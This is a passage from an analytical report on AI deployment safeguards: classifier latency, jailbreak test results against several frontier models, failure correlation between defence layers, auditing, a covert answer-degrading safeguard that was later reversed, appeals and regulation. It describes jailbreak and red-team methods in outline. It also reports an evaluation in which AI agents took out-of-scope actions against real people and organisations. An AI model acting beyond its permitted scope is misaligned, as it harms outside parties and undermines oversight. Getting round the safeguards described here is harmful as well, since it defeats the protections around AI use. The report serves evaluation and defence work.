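*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fourth arrangement. The user sees only sentences that have passed, and the model writes the next sentence while the classifier checks each one. The example answer needs 15 checks, compared with 300 if the classifier ran on every token.

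More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model designed to read complete answers, wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers at some point when it read them sentence by sentence. SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues trained on partial answers, had an average false alarm rate of 7.4% across five test sets. Even that rate would be far too high for a product if it held in ordinary traffic. A deployer should therefore measure false blocks with the classifier running as it will in service.

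A check that barely delays the first token can still add seconds to a long answer. In tests reported in *ADTGuard* (2026), a check that ran during generation raised the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds. The time to generate 1,024 tokens rose from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or about 12%.

If the classifier runs alongside the model without holding the text back, it has to work as fast as the model writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the time for one decision with the time the model takes to write one token. It reports 99.2 milliseconds per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 9.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A classifier that needs 50 milliseconds per decision could stop the larger model before the next token appeared, but the smaller model would already have written about five more tokens.

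Classifiers that reason before they answer are often too slow to run on every request. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured about ten seconds per verdict for one that writes out its reasoning and 68 milliseconds for one that gives only a label. A ten-second check before generation would delay the first word in the example from 0.4 to 10.4 seconds. It would do little harm as a second stage that few requests reach.

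Uber's choice of model involved a trade-off between speed, false blocks and missed attacks. Its agents wait for one check on the request and another on the answer, and Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently meet that limit because of network and serving time, so Uber compared models it could run itself. The fastest took 81 milliseconds at the median but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. The one Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100%, but it let through 15% of a set of attacks. A slower model, at 150 milliseconds, let through 7%.

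An average doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. After Uber had optimised its servers, the median check took about 25 milliseconds at 50 requests per second, but one in 100 took longer than 104 milliseconds. A conversation of ten exchanges involves 20 checks, so if slow checks occur at random, about 18% of these conversations will include at least one.

Some users wait much longer than others because the deployer handles suspicious users and requests differently. If a user seems to be breaking its rules, OpenAI may hold back the whole answer and release it only if it passes additional checks. It suggests that companies show a loading symbol in the meantime. On Anthropic's API, if a classifier stops a request before any output, the user waits through both the failed attempt and the fallback model's start. The deployer should measure these delays separately for users whose requests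 trigger a check, because they will barely change the average over all traffic.

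## Testing the safeguards separately and together

The result of a jailbreak test depends on which safeguards are running. Attacking the model alone shows how well its refusals resist jailbreaks. Running the classifiers over saved conversations shows what they catch, but not whether the model would have refused anyway. Attacking the full product shows what a user could obtain, but may not show which safeguard stopped the failed attempts.

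Public jailbreak claims often leave out which safeguard was bypassed. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic replied that the demonstration hadn't bypassed the safety classifiers (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). Both could be right if the prompt overcame the model's own refusals on a subject that the classifiers don't cover.

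The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had targeted real people and organisations on the internet in July 2026. IT Brief UK reported 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the models' safety filters were turned off. The incident is therefore evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves as an agent, but not about Fable 5's classifiers.

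### What the two system cards test

Anthropic and OpenAI both test several configurations. They also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusal training, to find out what a model could do if it never refused a request.

| What is running | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Many biology and chemistry ability tests | Some biology ability tests |
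| Model with its refusals, no classifiers | Cyber ability tests; harmful requests on many subjects | Biology refusals; jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity |
| Classifiers judged by themselves | Exploit-building sessions | Difficult conversations that experts have checked |
| Model and classifiers together | The same harmful requests; attacks on the cyber safeguards | Searches for jailbreaks; attacks by outside testers; SecureBio's refusal test |

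One of Anthropic's tests shows how a single layer can appear to have no effect. Anthropic sent harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, to both versions of its model. Mythos 5, without deployment safeguards, gave harmless responses to 97.09% of the requests. Fable 5, with its classifiers running, did so for 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The results were probably this close because most of the requests concerned subjects that Fable 5's classifiers don't cover.

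Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's app raised Fable 5's score to 98.51% and cut harmful responses by about half. In everyday policy areas, the system prompt therefore reduced harmful responses more than the classifiers did. It also raised refusals of benign requests from 0.01% to 0.49%.

OpenAI separates the layers more clearly in its jailbreak tests. For GPT-5.6, it significantly strengthened the classifiers and other parts outside the model, and for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. The rise from 59% to 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks is for the model alone, so it measures only the work on refusals. The full product probably improved by less than that, because GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers were already stopping some of the attacks that its refusals missed.

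Anthropic mostly attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards together, so its results don't show how much of the resistance came from refusals. It also gives no scores for Fable 5's cyber abilities. It reasons that the classifiers fire consistently and Opus 4.8 takes over when they do, so Fable 5 is effectively about as capable as Opus 4.8. This reasoning holds only if the classifiers fire before Fable 5 has done the valuable part of the work.

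### The 27 turns before the flag

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and up to 300 turns to build an exploit for each. It awards up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 made five attempts at each flaw under each of two conditions, for 410 sessions in total. In one condition, the software urged the model to continue if it gave up early. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones with the urging and 10.44 without it.

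Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of these 410 sessions, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic obtained the ability scores with the safeguards off, so a flag seems to have only labelled the session without stopping the model. The result therefore describes the classifiers, and the number of turns matters because the product would have let the model work until the flag.

Twenty-seven turns is 9% of the budget. The model starts with the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, so it could plausibly find the faulty code and crash the program in that time. A complete exploit usually takes longer, but the model could have finished one before the flag in a few sessions without the average showing it. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how many milestones the model had reached when each flag came. Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.56 milestones by itself, is a natural comparison. If Mythos 5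 had typically reached fewer than that by turn 27, an attacker would gain little from the late flag that they couldn't get from Opus 4.8.

The three missed sessions are 0.7% of the total, though a true miss rate of about 2% is also consistent with this result. More importantly, nobody was trying to hide anything from the classifiers, so the 407 flags show good coverage of one kind of openly offensive task but not how the classifiers would perform against an attacker who adapts.

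### Attacks on Fable 5

For the attack tests, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware and breaking into a target system. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete these tasks by design, so if an attacker couldn't get Fable 5 to finish one, the safeguards were the likely reason. Most testers used these tasks, but they attacked different configurations and put in very different amounts of work.

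| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then several steps of some longer tasks; no reliable completion |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
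| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with any harmful single request |
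| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's team obtained answers to single offensive questions within hours, but in the time available it made only partial progress on long tasks, where the model has to use tools over many steps. The team was working on changes that might have gone further.

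AISI warned that its timings don't measure the relative robustness of Fable 5's safeguards and can't be compared with those from its tests of other models. The testing window was short, the results were interim, and AISI had to spend some of the two days adapting its methods to long agentic tasks. It doesn't appear to have published a final result.

The bug bounty, which Anthropic ran with the testing company Gray Swan, is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each, so most can't have been very elaborate. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Most of the effort also targeted Opus 4.8, whose probe isn't identical to Fable 5's. The private contest used Fable 5 but had far fewer attempts, and it was so difficult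 that Anthropic later continued it as hourly paid work.

Trajectory Labs achieved more with one strategy and several days of work than most participants did with thousands of tries. It also tried an automated method that AISI had introduced in February for finding universal jailbreaks in well-defended systems. After about five days it had some success with single answers and limited progress on agentic tasks.

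The clean result against 30 public jailbreaks is consistent with AISI's success within hours, because AISI could invent new attacks during the test. An outside study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found a similar pattern. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attackers that adjusted to the model's replies.

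Anthropic's test with an automated attacker gives the best comparison between models because each faced the same tasks and the same attacking model. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, compared with 5% for Fable 5. Unlike the bounty's participants, it could rewind after a block. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

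### How bad is a successful jailbreak?

A count of jailbreaks doesn't distinguish trivial ones from dangerous ones. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The report led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass worked but gave attackers almost no new capability.

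Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores, so the same model behaviour can move down the scale as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before any other tool did would have been serious, but today every scanner detects it.

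Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest severity level, so the statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Outside checks of these judgements are limited. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", without giving figures. Government testers have helped before, when their universal jailbreak against earlier safeguards led Anthropic to do more than patch the individual flaw. But AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It could still find problems later, but users would already have the model.

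### Attacks on Astra

Much of OpenAI's internal testing used information that outsiders lack, including Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' private policies, so testers could see why an attack had failed and adjust it. They began with old jailbreaks and found no material loss of resistance. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. When testers searched for new methods, they found jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development. OpenAI added defences against these and continued testing.

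Four private companies then attacked Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI first checked whether each reported jailbreak enabled behaviour that the policy forbids. It then used part of ExploitBench, followed by the whole benchmark, to check whether the model still worked well under the jailbreak. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met both conditions.

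That is a stricter definition of success than getting single answers from Fable 5, as AISI did, so the two results don't show that Astra is harder to break. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the companies spent and gives less information about effort than Anthropic does, but it gives more about how each layer performs.

SecureBio's biology test, which ran with safeguards on, is closer to an ordinary user's experience. It mixes benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and counts as refusals both outright blocks and answers that a panel of AI judges considers empty of substance. The scores given earlier look different when expressed as errors:

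| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests marked for refusal that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Requests marked for refusal that got through | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Benign requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, but it also refused almost five times as many benign ones. It still fell short of the best systems at the time of the earlier test, which refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining model-level and system-level safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

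SecureBio noted of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers it counted as non-refusals varied substantially in risk, so Astra's 17.1% isn't a rate of dangerous answers.

### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose the model's refusals miss 5% of attacks and a classifier also misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If the failures are related, the joint rate is

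joint misses = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each safeguard and r is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one says nothing about the other, and 1 means that they always miss the same attacks. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%.

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
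|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many attacks get past both as would if the misses were independent. Halving each miss rate to 2.5% would only reduce the joint rate to 1.3%, while keeping both at 5% and lowering the correlation to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.7%. A developer may therefore stop more attacks by choosing a second safeguard that misses different attacks from the first than by improving both.

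OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals and classifiers separately to "decorrelate" them. This should help, because a quirk in one set of training examples won't automatically appear in the other, but it can't remove every shared cause of failure. Both layers enforce OpenAI's view of what is dangerous, so both could fail to cover a method that its experts overlooked. A disguised request that gets past one language model may also get past another.

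OpenAI doesn't publish a correlation between the model's misses and the classifier's, but a developer can estimate one by sending the same attacks to the model alone, the classifier alone and the two together. Separate scores from different sets of prompts, however accurate, don't show how often both layers miss the same attack. Suppose each layer misses 50 of 1,000 attacks. Two or three attacks should get past both layers if the misses are independent, and about 26 if the correlation is 0.5, a difference that a test of this size would easily detect.

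A persistent attacker can get past even independent layers. If each of 1,000 varied attempts has a 0.25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 92%. An attacker who learns from each failure will also concentrate on the kinds of prompts that both layers handle badly, so the correlation between the layers' failures on a fixed set of prompts is probably lower than it would be under such an attack.

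Diverse layers also block more legitimate requests. If two layers each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate requests and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 2%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they stop about 1.5%, because more of the mistakes fall on the same requests.

### Defences that weaken each other

The calculation so far assumes that adding a second safeguard leaves the first unchanged. This is reasonable when one safeguard is a separate classifier that reads text, but less so when both alter the same weights, as refusal training and unlearning do.

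Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested this by applying defences one after another. They used two methods each for safety, privacy and fairness. One safety method trains a model to prefer harmless answers, and the other trains it to resist disturbed inputs. The privacy methods are NPO and RMU, the unlearning techniques described earlier, and the fairness methods reduce stereotypes. They tested every ordered pair of methods with different aims on six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, 144 combinations in all.

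They measured each risk before any defence, after the first defence and after the second. Safety risk was the share of 404 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. Privacy risk was how much text about fictional authors the model could still reproduce, and fairness risk was how far its preferences leaned towards or away from stereotypes. To compare losses, they calculated

share of protection lost = (risk after second − risk after first) / (original risk − risk after first)

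On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, preference training lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 65% to 46.7%. Unlearning with NPO then raised it to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the improvement. When NPO followed the other safety method on the same model, the rate fell further.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, or 40%, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. This happened in 30 of the 48 combinations that began with fairness, 18 of 48 that began with safety and nine of 48 that began with privacy. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, mostly stayed close to its original level, so a developer who checked only MMLU and the second defence would have missed the damage to the first.

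The order made a large difference for unlearning and refusals. When safety training came first and unlearning second, the earlier protection weakened in nine of 24 cases, by up to 70% of its original gain. When unlearning came first, the earlier protection weakened in eight of 24 cases, but never by more than about 5%. These results favour unlearning first, at least on these models, but they do not show whether the unlearning would survive a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

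Meng and colleagues looked for a cause in 11 of the combinations. They found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to each risk, then checked which way each defence moved the activations. The two defences moved them in opposite directions in all eight cases where the earlier protection had weakened, and in the same direction in the other three. The researchers then penalised opposing movements while training the second defence. In six conflicts, this prevented all or nearly all of the loss in earlier protection and kept at least 97% of the second defence's gain.

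The study ran each combination once, so the 40% isn't a reliable estimate of how often such conflicts occur, and a different random start might change individual results. The models are also small by current standards. The study is better evidence that conflicts can happen, so developers should repeat the old safety tests after adding any new defence to the weights. They should also retest activation probes, particularly after RMU, which changes the activations the probes read.

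### How far the three methods can be compared

Researchers measure the three safeguards differently, and no formula converts one result into another. They usually test weight edits that remove knowledge against an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them, and measure how much training it takes to restore the model's score on a knowledge test. They test refusals against an attacker who can only send text, and measure the share of prompts that the model resists. For classifiers, they may count hours of expert work or successful attacks per thousand queries.

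Whether a safeguard resists an attack depends on the size of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning that took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 of computing at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt the attack that beat a version of Fable 5's safeguards, or $5,000 of labour at a hypothetical $1,000 a day. These results don't show whether removal or classifiers are stronger, because the classifiers failed against a more expensive attack than the one removal withstood, and the attackers had different goals. One was trying to recover knowledge of biology, the other to complete a hacking task.

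Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI both used ExploitBench, but Anthropic reported how many ordinary sessions its classifiers flagged, while OpenAI reported whether jailbreaks led to working exploits. Anthropic's ability score also counts the milestones reached over three attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI's counts those reached over five.

The most reliable comparisons keep the tester, tasks and scoring fixed and change only the system. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra nearly do this, as do the automated attacker's results for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But these systems differ from one another in both model and safeguards, so readers can use the results to rank whole products but not to identify which safeguard made the difference.

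To compare the methods themselves, a developer would have to test several versions of one model, using the same attackers, tasks and budget for each: one version with refusal training alone, one with classifiers alone, one with the knowledge removed, and one with all three. Switching classifiers on and off is easy, and many developers already keep a helpful-only version. The version with filtered training data is expensive because it needs its own pretraining run. An unlearned version would be cheaper, but its results wouldn't apply to filtering.

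## Making safeguards visible and open to audit

Test scores describe how a safeguard behaves on average but don't explain why it blocked a particular request. A blocked user may want to know that a safeguard intervened, roughly which rule it applied and how to object. A company whose product uses the model has to explain the block to its customers, so it also needs a record of which model wrote each answer and how often the safeguards intervened. An outside evaluator or regulator mainly wants to check the developer's published figures, which requires access to classifier versions, thresholds and known errors.

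### What evidence each safeguard leaves

| Safeguard | What remains after one request | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A decision, a score, the threshold and the classifier's version, if the deployer logs them | Whether the text deserved the score, unless somebody kept the text |
| Refusal training | The wording of the refusal | Whether the training, the system prompt or a misreading caused it |
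| Removal | An ordinary answer, possibly a bad one | Whether the model would have answered better without the removal |

Classifiers are the easiest of the three to audit. Suppose a log shows that version 12 of a classifier gave a request a score of 0.83 when the threshold was 0.80. If the deployer has kept the text and the old classifier, an auditor can rerun the check, confirm the score and see that a threshold of 0.85 would have let the request through.

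A refusal comes with no score to check. The model's stated reason is itself generated text and can be misleading, as can its chain of thought. An auditor can instead send two versions of the request, differing in one detail, many times each. If the model refuses 18 out of 20 times when the question mentions a virus but only 2 out of 20 when it mentions a bacterium, the word clearly affects whether it refuses, though the original refusal may still have had another cause.

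Removing knowledge from a model produces no event to log, because the model just answers badly when asked about the missing material. The developer can show which documents it filtered out and how the finished model scored on knowledge tests before and after fine-tuning. But it can't show that the removal caused a particular wrong answer about virology, because models also get virology wrong for other reasons.

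### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Users can't object to a safeguard they don't notice. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one paragraph of the 319-page system card described a safeguard that would be invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a few parameters.

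Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures suggest a heavy effect on a few customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations with average traffic, the safeguard would weaken responses to about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

Anthropic's reasons for adding the safeguard were separate from its reasons for hiding it. It added the safeguard because it worried about speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban does little to stop the companies most willing to break it.

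In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes a statement giving Anthropic's reasons for secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives.

The argument for hiding the safeguard has some force, because a user who sees every fallback can reword a request until the notice disappears, and the developer then has to block a wider range of requests. But the developer had disclosed the safeguard in the system card, so a determined competitor could still have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's and looked for a drop in quality. Honest users would have been easier to fool, since they had no reason to run that comparison.

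Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several, which raise two different objections, one of them to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* would have accepted a refusal or an error code, but compared the hidden limits to taking customers' money and poisoning their code.

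The other objection is to the restriction itself, whether or not it is hidden. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everybody else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's stated target was narrower, but under a hidden safeguard those researchers couldn't have checked whether it had affected them by mistake.

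Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and the company apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The change addressed only the first objection. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic also warned that with visible safeguards, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visibility may still be worthwhile even if errors become much more common, because a hidden error does more harm to the user it affects. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the responses to 100 requests, and each error leads to $500 of wasted debugging, for a total of $50,000. A visible safeguard that makes ten times as many errors, each causing $1 of inconvenience from a weaker model,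 would cost users $1,000.

Visible mistakes are also easier to report. In a comment on the blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a user described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the user wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

By September, Anthropic had listed frontier AI development among the categories with few false positives, but it gave no rate. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it has since added a similar classifier to Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5.

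The episode also left a gap in the official record. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted in the changelog that the safeguard's behaviour and description had changed. The rewritten section covers only the visible version and omits the three methods and the 0.03% estimate. An auditor who wants to know what customers were using on 10 June needs the earlier edition or a quotation from it.

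### What a blocked request returns

When Anthropic's apps fall back to another model, they notify the user and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users who do not want a weaker model's answer can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation.

Software that uses the API gets a more detailed record. Anthropic returns a blocked request with the HTTP code 200, which normally means success, and sets a field called stop_reason to "refusal". A company that monitors only error codes will therefore miss every block. The response also gives an explanation in words and one of five categories:

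- cyber: exploits, malware and similar work;
- bio: dangerous biological methods;
- frontier_llm: development of competing AI models;
- reasoning_extraction: attempts to get the model's internal reasoning written out in the answer;
- general_harms: anything else that the usage policy forbids.

Some refusals fit no named category. For these, the category and explanation stay empty, so the company has nothing to pass on to its customer.

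The wording of the explanation can change, and Anthropic advises developers to display it but not build logic on it. Anthropic's sample explanation for a cyber block mentions possible "cyber harm", while for the same category AWS shows a different sentence that cites Anthropic's usage policy. Software should therefore sort blocks by category.

When a company has set up a fallback model, the response includes the name of the model that produced the final answer. A marker in the text shows where one model handed over to another and which category caused it, and a separate list records every attempt. A company that keeps its own logs can still miss a substitution in two cases. First, the opening message of a streamed answer contains the name of the model that starts writing. If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 partway through, a log based only on that message will attribute Opus's text to Fable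 5. Second, when later requests in a conversation go straight to the fallback model, their answers have no handover marker because no model declined them. The list of attempts shows the substitution in both cases.

These fields show a customer that a biology check stopped the request, but they omit the score, the threshold, the classifier's version and the passage that triggered the check. If one paragraph in a 50-page attachment triggered it, the customer has to find that paragraph by trial and error. One reason to withhold the score is that an attacker could reword a request repeatedly and watch the number fall. That reason doesn't apply to an outside evaluator under contract, such as the private companies that attacked Astra for OpenAI.

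### Appealing a block or a ban

A user who thinks a block was wrong can report it through the app's feedback button, and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. That may help future users, but it doesn't answer the original question. The verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences are a better option for people whose legitimate work keeps triggering blocks.

Users can appeal account penalties. At Anthropic, banned users can log in and fill out a form, which the safeguards team reviews. A user in good standing whose organisation is on hold can request a review from the login screen. Users who receive a mistaken warning can send an email. For API customers, warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so a company may have to find out which of its users caused a warning before it can contest it.

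Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, receiving 35,000 appeals and overturning about 1,000 bans. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded, or one for every 690 bans. Neither figure is the rate of mistaken bans, because most banned users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 20,000 bans were mistaken. The true number could be lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal, or higher if reviewers upheld some bans wrongly. An independent review of a random sample of bans would give a better estimate.

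### Keeping evidence without reading everything

A developer needs the original text to review an appeal or rerun a classifier, but customers may not want the developer to keep it. Many business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer stores no prompts or answers after processing them. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced this with a minimum retention period of 30 days.

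Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the "best-of-N" jailbreak, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. This attack shows up only across many requests, so a classifier that checks each variation separately may miss it. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

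Anthropic deletes the text of conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Three months later, an auditor may still find the flagged conversations and can check how many were flagged correctly, but most of the attacks that the systems missed will have been deleted.

Misses are hard to find even while the text exists. In the earlier example, the classifier missed five harmful requests among 10 million. An auditor who picked allowed requests at random would have to read about two million to expect to find one of them. Reviewing requests that scored just below the threshold is far more efficient, but it won't find an attack that the classifier scored as harmless, so auditors need attack tests as well as logs.

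OpenAI kept zero data retention for Astra and accepted weaker monitoring in some cases, such as when its misalignment monitor can't link API requests together. Zero retention also means OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. Customers with the strictest privacy terms may therefore get the least information about why their agents stopped.

Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns without letting their own staff read the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it in its own records and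 can share text with OpenAI to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that the technical details weren't public at the time of the preview, so outsiders couldn't check that OpenAI's staff would be unable to read the content.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned monitoring system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. It automatically scans a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer's own staff for review. Banks and law firms asked for this because their rules restrict who may see client information. Until the system is ready, some customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that the real-time classifiers still apply to all of that traffic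 and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

Leaving the evidence with the customer works well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch both. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the customer then holds the records and reviews the flags on its own activity. OpenAI could still use its category and severity signal to suspend such an account, but without the text it would be harder to prove to a regulator that the suspension was justified.

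### What the law requires developers to document

Current rules on general-purpose AI mostly require documents about a model and its safeguards as a whole. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include how the provider curated its training data, with filtering named as an example. The provider must therefore document pretraining data filtering even if it never mentions it in public. For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adversarial testing and changes such as alignment and fine-tuning, which would include refusal training. The annex doesn't name classifiers, and the nearest item is a description of how the system's software components fit together.

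Companies that build on a model are entitled to separate documentation of its capabilities and limitations. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on safeguards. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, describing its safety measures and their limitations. Those that sign the transparency chapter keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years, which would help an auditor trace a change like the one to Fable 5's system card.

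California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside parties to assess whether the measures work. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

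The AI Act's rules on logs cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and start later than its rules for general-purpose models. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An employer with a zero-retention agreement would have to store the logs itself, since its model provider won't have them. The law can also override such an agreement. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review, even for zero-retention customers, because US law requires it to report them.

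None of these provisions requires a developer to tell a user when a safeguard has weakened a particular answer. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in a public document on release day, but users still couldn't tell which answers it had affected.

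## Updating safeguards after release

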